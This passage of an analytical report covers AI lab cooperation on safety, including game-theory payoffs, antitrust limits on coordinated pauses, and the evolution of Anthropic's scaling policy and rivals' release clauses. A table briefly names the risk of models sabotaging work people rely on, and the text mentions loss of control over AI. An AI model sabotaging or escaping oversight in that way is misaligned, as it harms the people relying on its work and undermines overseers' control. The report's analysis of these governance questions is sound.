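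If the sender gains only 0.1, the exchange is a mild prisoner's dilemma. Two labs that warn each other get 0.9 each, and two silent labs get nothing. A lab that receives a warning but sends none gets 1, while its partner loses 0.1. By the formula used earlier for repeated games, a lab will keep sending warnings if it gives the next round a weight of at least 0.1 and its partner notices silence after one round. If noticing takes four rounds, the weight must be at least 0.56. In the original game between careful and hurried labs, these figures were 0.5 and 0.84. If rivals notice after one round, a lab that gives the next round a weight of 0.3 would therefore keep sharing warnings but break a promise to delay a release.

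### Several weeks of talks in 2026

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Three days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. But The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks by then.

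The known part of this work was planning for a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed in July that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. None of these reports describes joint tests of unreleased models or an agreement to delay a model.

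The companies first wanted federal oversight for the new body, but decided to proceed without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on an account in The Information. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would also work out how labs should carry out safety promises they have already made, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of the same account.

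This last task could make the 2023 commitments less vague, for example by defining which tests count as adequate red-teaming. But the body's enforcement powers remain unsettled, and the comparison with FINRA is weak on this point. Most American brokers that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them under federal supervision, but a lab could presumably leave a private standards body whenever its rules became burdensome.

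It is also unclear which developers the standards would cover. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though their models might qualify later. If those developers kept releasing models without the same tests, only the labs that did the testing would bear its cost. Two days before Lehane spoke, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

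### Whether sharing builds trust

Threat information can benefit every member as soon as it arrives, whereas an agreement to accept a burden or a delay requires each lab to give something up now in return for rivals' restraint, which it may not be able to observe. The Frontier Model Forum writes in its 2026 brief that information sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value if companies fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. A promise to delay carries more of that risk, so it needs considerably more trust.

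A lab that shares threat information gives its rivals little evidence that it would also keep a promise that is harder to keep. Suppose a rival thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful, meaning that it would honour a promise to delay, or opportunist. If 95 percent of careful labs and 85 percent of opportunists would share threat information, seeing the lab share raises the chance that it is careful only to about 53 percent. If 90 percent of careful labs but only 20 percent of opportunists would delay a model by a month, seeing the lab do so raises the chance to about 82 percent. Only the delay brings the rival above the roughly 67 percent confidence that a lab needed in the earlier assurance game before being careful was worthwhile.

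Events since 2023 partly fit the idea that cooperation grows with practice. The three labs that exchanged information on distillation in April 2026 were planning a standards body together by September. But these are also the three leading American labs, and they faced the same public pressure. The White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to 李. They might have begun the same talks without the Forum.

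Meta's case suggests sharing information does not reliably lead to support for stricter arrangements. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the 2025 agreement, yet 李 reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the plan for a regulator run jointly by government and industry. Meta's position is consistent if it benefits from other labs' warnings but would lose by accepting outside tests.

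The Forum may still make a more demanding agreement easier, even if its members do not come to trust each other's motives. Staff at the six companies now have secure channels and legal procedures for talking to each other, which took well over a year to set up. The Forum has also published guidance on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. It manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme supported by its founding members and several philanthropists. One of the fund's grants supported a set of 322 questions that test whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Two labs could promise each other to run that test before releasing a model and to publish the score.

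Askell and colleagues recommended that labs open their work to outside scrutiny in small steps. After the 2025 exchange, a natural next step would be for two labs to give each other access to a new model two weeks before release and wait for the results. Each would make a small sacrifice that the other could see, and a lab that released early would show within days that its promises were unreliable. But the competitors would also have to tell each other their release dates and agree not to launch before a certain day.

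## What antitrust law lets rival labs promise each other

Two labs that agree not to launch before a certain day may break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on deals between competitors. It prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies agreed and that their agreement restrained competition unreasonably.

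The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general, customers and rivals can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses, and they can demand the whole sum from any one of the companies found liable.

### What counts as an agreement

An unsigned understanding between two competitors can violate antitrust law, and the Justice Department treats the agreement itself as the offence, according to a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a survey by the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead. Two labs that unlawfully agreed to hold back their models could be prosecuted even if both then released them on time.

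Companies that merely behave alike do not violate section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons not to expand. Similarly, lab B may delay a model because it saw lab A delay one. The labs could also follow GRIM, the strategy of cooperating until a rival defects, as long as each adopted it alone and sought no assurance from the others.

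A pledge assures each lab that its rivals will act the same way, and it is hard to say how much of that assurance turns similar behaviour into an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose new terms on competing cinemas. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had discussed the request with each other, but the Supreme Court accepted that they had an agreement because each knew that the plan needed the others. If a lab asks five rivals to join the same pause and all five do, a court could infer an agreement in the same way.

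A company can face an antitrust case over an offer that nobody accepts. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had offered on a call with investors to end a price war with the company's only rival. The FTC called this an invitation to collude. A lab that announces it will pause if its rivals do is also making a conditional offer, though it can argue that its audience is governments and the public and that its aim is safety.

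### When courts listen to reasons

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff first has to show real harm, such as higher prices or fewer products. The companies can respond by showing a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

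Courts condemn some agreements without considering any justification, a rule called per se illegality. The usual examples are agreements to fix prices, divide a market or limit output. Courts treat output limits as harshly as price-fixing because companies that agree to sell less can charge more without discussing prices.

The association that runs American college sport once limited how many football games each university could show on television. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that it would ordinarily condemn such a limit per se, but it used the rule of reason because teams cannot play each other unless they agree on some rules. The association still lost because its plan had raised prices and reduced the number of games on television. Labs would struggle to get their agreements reviewed under the rule of reason with the same argument, because one lab can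 build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous, because Congress had chosen competition and a defendant could not escape the statute by arguing that competition was bad for its industry.

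Safety can still count in antitrust law when it makes a market work better. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, so a common test that lets them compare models helps competition. Protecting people who never buy the product benefits society but does little for competition. Askell and colleagues gave harm to such people as a main reason the market rewards too little care. Courts may therefore give little weight to protecting them, even though that protection is what makes a shared pledge worth having.

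European law has a similar structure. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, explain that Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, while Article 101(3) exempts some agreements whose benefits make up for the harm. The rules apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, and fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield examine fourteen ways AI companies might cooperate and think that none should raise serious concerns if carefully structured. Their analysis predates any request that the leading labs stop at the same time.

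### Four promises under the same test

| Promise | Do the labs have an agreement? | Does it limit what they sell? | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 White House commitments | Arguably, since all accepted a common text | No | Rule of reason, with little harm to prove |
| OpenAI's assist clause | Only once a rival accepts OpenAI's help | Yes, if OpenAI withdraws its own models | Some risk of per se illegality |
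| A joint testing standard | Yes | Only if a lab must pass before it releases | Rule of reason, unless it works as a disguised limit |
| A coordinated pause | Yes, unless each lab decides alone | Yes | Serious risk of per se illegality |

Each company made the 2023 commitments to the government rather than to its competitors, but each knew what the others were promising, so a plaintiff could compare the companies to the eight film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. The plaintiff would have trouble finding any harm, because the companies did not promise to sell less, charge more or wait for each other. The lack of such promises made the commitments fairly safe in antitrust law, but it also meant that they did little about a safety race. The riskiest commitment was probably the one on sharing information, because a discussion of a new model's dangers could easily turn to its release date.

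*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) divides OpenAI's assist clause into two promises, to stop competing with a careful rival and to assist it. If OpenAI only stopped competing, it would be acting alone, and section 1 would not apply. But the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, on terms the two would negotiate, and they might then have an agreement to limit output. The clause would apply when one project was close to success and few others could challenge it, so OpenAI's withdrawal might do unusual harm to competition. The two labs could merge their projects instead, but merger law would then apply.

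A joint testing standard is legally safer. Felstead's survey suggests that shared red-teaming methods and benchmarks would probably count as joint research, which gets more lenient treatment by statute. Bodies that write standards through an open process can also get that treatment, although the statute protects them more than it protects the companies taking part.

Companies have used safety standards against competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring, who said plastic pipe was dangerous, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its model code. The Supreme Court let a verdict against one of the steel companies stand. An AI testing standard could similarly exclude competitors if, for instance, it required a form of monitoring that developers of open models cannot provide. Labs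 can reduce this risk by letting outsiders help write the standard and by tying each requirement to a specific danger.

Antitrust risk also depends on what labs agree to do with test results. Labs that agree only on how to measure a model's help with biological weapons, and to publish the scores, can each still release whatever they like. An agreement not to release any model that scores above 60 limits output. It would do more to slow a race, but the labs would have to defend it much as they would a pause.

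### Four ways to design a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. When a lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the lab stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. The other labs, once notified, stop work on similar models too, and no lab publishes related research during the pause. The labs resume when someone has investigated the danger and put adequate safeguards in place. If lab A's model turns out to help with biological weapons, lab B may have to stop work on a similar model that has passed every test, and lab B's customers would have to wait because of another company's failure.

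*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the four versions of a pause that Alaga and Schuett described. In the voluntary version, the labs promise nothing, and public pressure encourages them to pause. This raises little antitrust concern because each lab decides for itself, but it also leaves each lab afraid that the others will carry on. The paper's example is a 2023 open letter that asked all labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

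In the second version, the labs sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to notify each other of failures, and to pause until the danger has passed. A plaintiff would hardly need to prove an agreement, since the labs have put one in writing. Because they have agreed to supply less, a court could well condemn the contract as illegal per se.

The third version is meant to avoid this by putting an auditor between the labs. Each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells every lab to stop when one of them fails. The labs do not need to reveal their plans to each other, and an independent auditor who applies fixed criteria would have no reason to favour any of them. Felstead thinks this gives the labs a respectable argument for the rule of reason. But one lab's failure still stops another lab's work, and the separate contracts might not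 help much, because the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* were found to have conspired without signing a contract with each other.

In the last design, a law requires the pause, so the labs have no agreement to defend. This is the only one of the four designs that binds the labs and largely avoids the antitrust problem, but a legislature has to act before the danger arrives.

A pause the labs impose on themselves is more likely to hold if it has the features below, but Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff.

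| Feature | How it helps the pause hold | What it could show in court |
|---|---|---|
| Written terms | The labs can recognise a breach | That they made an agreement, and what it was |
| Notice of failed tests | Everyone knows when to stop | That they exchanged sensitive information |
| Inspections | A breach comes to light sooner | That they monitored each other's compliance |
| Penalties | Hurrying alone pays less | That each meant to bind the others |

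Removing these features reduces the labs' legal risk but also makes the pause easier to break. If lawyers persuade the labs to give up inspections, for example, a lab could hurry for several rounds before its rivals noticed.

Courts also generally refuse to enforce a contract whose terms violate antitrust law. If two labs agreed to an unlawful pause and one broke it, the other could not sue, even if they had agreed on damages in advance. It could punish the breach only by speeding up its own work.

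### When a government arranges the promise

A government's involvement in a pledge usually does not protect labs from antitrust liability unless a statute says so. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and they argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions because officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised. By this reasoning, the companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 got no immunity by doing so. They did get some practical protection, since the Justice Department is unlikely to sue over a promise that the president has just praised. But a later administration might sue, and private plaintiffs could do so at any time.

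Companies may jointly ask a government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The labs could therefore campaign together for a compulsory pause, even though they might not be allowed to agree privately to pause. State governments can also shield private agreements from antitrust law if they have a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervise what the companies do. A White House request does not provide this protection, because the doctrine exists out of respect for the states.

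Congress has created one formal way for the federal government to broker agreements between rivals. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence to antitrust claims if they take part in a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence, under rules that involve the attorney general. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic in 2020. It might suit an agreement to protect models from foreign spies, but a court could doubt that it covers a general slowdown in AI development.

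### What happened when carmakers cooperated on emissions

Carmakers have made agreements about pollution that resemble safety pledges, and antitrust authorities have investigated at least three of them. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. The companies had agreed to share patents on anti-smog devices without royalties, which looked like cooperation in the public interest. The Department alleged that since 1953 they had also used the arrangement to avoid competing on these devices and to delay installing them. A company gains little by inventing a device first if its rivals get it at the same time. The companies settled that year, without a trial or an admission of guilt, through a consent decree that barred them from jointly delaying the devices.

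In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three companies could inject a urea solution into diesel exhaust to clean it more thoroughly than the law required. Between 2009 and 2014 they coordinated the size of the tanks that held the solution and assured each other that none would compete by going beyond the legal minimum. The Commission accepted some of their other cooperation, such as a common design for the tank's filler neck.

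In both cases the authorities objected that the companies had jointly provided less protection than they could have. A pledge among AI labs might unintentionally have the same effect. If five labs agree to spend a month testing each model, a lab that would have spent three months may decide that one is enough. The labs could reduce this danger by describing the month as a minimum and leaving each other free to do more and advertise it.

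The third case is closer to what the labs say they want. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a deal with California's air regulator to cut their cars' emissions faster than the Trump administration planned to require. Within weeks, the Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether the four had unlawfully agreed with each other. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing charges. John Elias, a lawyer in the Department, later told Congress that the Department's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president attacked the deal on Twitter.

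Each of the four carmakers could reasonably argue that it had made its promise to a regulator and for its own reasons, including wanting one set of rules across the country. They still faced months of investigation, which closed without a ruling that the deal was lawful. A lab considering a pledge has to allow for an administration that dislikes the pledge, as well as for what a court would eventually decide.

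### Legal tools for making cooperation safer

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to companies that make or carry out a joint research contract. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple that amount. Suppose two labs plan a joint testing programme that their lawyers consider 95 percent likely to be lawful, and customers could prove $1 billion in losses if a court condemned it. A lab that might have to pay all the damages faces an expected cost of $150 million without notification and $50 million with it. If the programme is worth $100 million to the lab, it should join only after filing the notice.

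The Act does not cover an agreement to pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict how the participants market or supply their products. It may not cover researchers who telephone a colleague at another lab either, since its protection depends on a contract. Felstead's survey proposes extending the Act to pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

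Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Getting one can take months, which is too slow for researchers who have found an urgent weakness, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out. The delay matters less for a testing standard that labs expect to use for years.

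Until recently, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000. These described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. A research project qualified if at least three independent efforts could compete with it, and other collaborations qualified if the participants had no more than 20 percent of the market. The zones would have been of little use for slowing a race, because a pledge works best when all the leading labs join, which leaves few comparable competitors outside it.

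The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into whether to write new ones, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026), and took comments until 24 April. Several organisations asked for guidance on AI safety, but Just Security's article noted in August that the agencies had still issued none on AI security risks.

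Congress could go further, as it did with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without violating antitrust law. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap keeps that protection in force only until 11 December 2026.

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which they modelled on the 2015 law. Banks presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, but it would also cover weapons of mass destruction, serious threats to infrastructure, loss of control over AI and some kinds of self-improving AI. To address these risks, labs could share information and could agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release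 of models. The second permission matters more for a pause, because other safe harbours don't cover such limits on output.

The labs would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction before they began. They would not have to wait for approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notice would stay secret, which would protect sensitive information but might keep customers and smaller competitors from learning why a model was late.

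In court, the labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving another purpose. That could be difficult because a lab that is behind gains commercially when the leader pauses, and a court might conclude from a single email about catching up that safety was not the lab's only aim. The attorney general could also stop an agreement that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a careless developer take the lead.

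Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. Even if it did, the bill would not bind the European Commission, so labs with European customers would still have to satisfy Article 101. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, the FTC's chairman said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

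### Is the obstacle real?

Just Security's article argues that antitrust law is a central reason why labs do not cooperate more. It reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns in private meetings. It also quotes the Frontier Model Forum's director, Meserole, who told Congress that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report that three members were sharing information to detect distillation, which is only the first step in countering it. People who had helped develop the bill wrote the article, so they had a stake in showing it was needed, but Meserole's testimony is fairly specific.

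Cybersecurity offers a precedent for clarifying what rivals may share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said the law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. Congress still passed an antitrust exemption for such sharing the next year, because the agencies could not speak for private plaintiffs or the states. The exemption may have changed little about what was lawful, but it made the law much clearer.

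Others think antitrust law already lets the labs cooperate extensively on safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs can do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI's Lehane said in September that the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Felstead's survey concludes that most joint testing and incident sharing would probably survive a legal challenge, but that a lawful project can still be too risky if defending it would take years.

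The antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. One said that companies had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that, after *Professional Engineers*, courts could weigh safety against lost competition. The experts were anonymous volunteers from the Chamber's own panel, so their answers are a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each view is.

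Part of the disagreement comes from treating all cooperation alike. The law already leaves considerable room for shared tests and warnings about weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption. The main burden for this kind of work is time spent with lawyers, which guidance could reduce. An agreement to delay models faces a much more serious obstacle, because it limits output and courts may not accept its best justification. By September 2026, customers had already sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

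Just Security's article concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries, not just antitrust law, may limit cooperation between the labs. An antitrust exemption would let the labs agree to an enforceable pause with inspections and penalties, but a lab that expects to win by hurrying would still have no reason to sign.

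## Anthropic's promise to pause and the release clauses of its rivals

A lab can largely avoid these antitrust problems by making its promise alone. Anthropic made an unusually demanding promise of this kind on 19 September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to pause the training and release of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Keeping this promise could have delayed Anthropic by months, whereas the White House commitments of two months earlier required hardly any waiting.

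Anthropic's policy was the first safety framework, a published document in which a lab says which safeguards it will apply if its models have particular dangerous capabilities. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that the Centre for the Governance of AI published.

### How the thresholds worked

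Anthropic wrote the policy as a set of if-then rules. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft before it went further. It sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models in 2023 needed ASL-2 safeguards, and the first seriously dangerous models would need ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

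The first version also required Anthropic to repeat its tests whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests had to leave a margin of sixfold growth in effective compute before a threshold. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that passed one round should not have been able to cross the threshold before the next.

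These rules were definite enough that an informed outsider could have recognised a breach. After a year, Anthropic itself reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold, instead of running preset tests. It had reasons for these changes, since hurried tests are often poor and preset tests can miss new dangers. But it is much easier to dispute whether a model is far enough from a threshold than whether a set number of days has passed.

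Anthropic did not make its promise conditional on what other labs promised. It hoped that a race to the top would lead them to publish similar policies, which might then become industry standards or laws. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would also have evidence it could use to persuade other companies and governments to require the same safeguards. It expected to meet the early levels by itself but to need help with some later ones, such as protecting models from state-backed attackers. The plan therefore depended on others joining before models reached those later levels.

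### Seoul and the frameworks that followed

Other companies did at least publish frameworks of their own. OpenAI released its first in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable unless it could reduce them.

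The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds. The White House commitments had included no such promise. But each company chose its own thresholds, so a company could set them high enough that it would never have to stop.

A missing framework is easy to notice. If Williams and Freund's count is complete, only twelve companies had a framework by early 2026, so at least four of the sixteen signatories had broken their promise. The Seoul text set no penalty for breaking it.

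The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and during development of a model at the Critical level. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Meta said in its February 2025 framework that it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. All three companies described circumstances in which they would hold a model back, but they also included clauses that could release them from these commitments.

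### Reciprocity or permission

In April 2025, OpenAI added a release clause, a term that lets a lab relax a safeguard when a rival proceeds without one. OpenAI wrote that if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

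Anthropic's pledge had a release clause (Williams and Freund call it an escape clause) from the start, and Anthropic widened it in 2024. Google DeepMind described some of its measures as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework has a similar effect, because Meta's model does not uniquely enable an attack that a rival's model already makes possible.

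| Framework | What may release the lab | What the lab must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its limits only where AI helps to stop that actor |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
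| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other labs do not adopt similar measures | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other models or tools already make the attack possible | Not specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change, announce it and stay more protective than the rival |

Release clauses were part of the idea from the beginning. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, developed it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) quotes METR's original advice that a lab could continue if it thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The lab should then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.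 OpenAI's clause requires less candour, since OpenAI would announce a change in its safeguards but maintain that the change did little harm.

One can read a release clause as reciprocity, since a rival that hurries can expect that the others may soon hurry too. The clause also spares the careful lab the payoff of 0, so the lab can promise more. It deters a rival only if the rival prefers everyone being careful to no one being careful, and if the other labs notice when it stops being careful. OpenAI, for example, can test how well a rival's released model resists misuse, but it would struggle to confirm how well the rival guards its weights.

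The less flattering reading is that the clause lets every lab follow the least careful one, which may have promised nothing and may not mind if its rivals drop their safeguards. If a lab has four rivals, and each has a 10 percent chance every year of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the chance that at least one of them does so within three years is about 72 percent. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the fall only slightly if the rival is very careless. If safeguards were scored out of 100, a lab at 80 could drop to 21 if its rival were at 20.

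OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully may not help much either. Suppose an attacker needs only one poorly guarded model, so the first such model creates a 10 percent chance of disaster and each further one adds one percentage point. Once one of five labs has dropped its safeguards, each of the others can truthfully say that following it would add only one point. If they all follow, the risk is 14 percent. A lab that then restores its safeguards alone lowers the risk only to 13 percent, although all five together could lower it to zero. The labs have moved from the good equilibrium of an assurance game to the bad one, and the release clauses don't require them to try to move back.

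### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the labs with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

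Anthropic now distinguishes between what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks every frontier lab should do.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to all frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams could do little more harm by using or stealing the model |
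| Models that help expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Models that could sabotage work people rely on them for | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
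| Models that automate or greatly speed up AI research | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, examine the models' behaviour and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that state-backed users, insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

The security recommended in the second and fourth rows is roughly the level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4, which is meant to stop states from stealing model weights. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's earlier policy treated this level as the company's own future obligation.

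Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe those rivals' capabilities and safeguards in the report and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. This makes the reasoning behind a release clause part of Anthropic's regular procedure.

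Some Roadmap goals are specific enough to check. In February 2026 Anthropic said that by 1 January 2027 it would find ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran from April to September. This is a real result and came nearly three months early, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

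An appendix to version 3.0 contains the closest thing to a conditional commitment. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that those models are safe, it will match those arguments and delay its own models until it can do so. It will also delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not to delay. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

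Williams and Freund observe that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards for future models and could relax them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it is clearly ahead. The change matters a good deal if other labs adopt the same rule. Under the old rule, two labs would both start out careful and stay that way, because neither would relax until the other did. Under the new one, they would both start out less careful and might wait indefinitely for proof that the other is careful, even if each would strengthen its safeguards once it had that proof. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and offered a conditional pause.

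### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic says in its defence that the old policy partly worked but could not do what people expected of it. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy, because doing so required work from many teams with other priorities.

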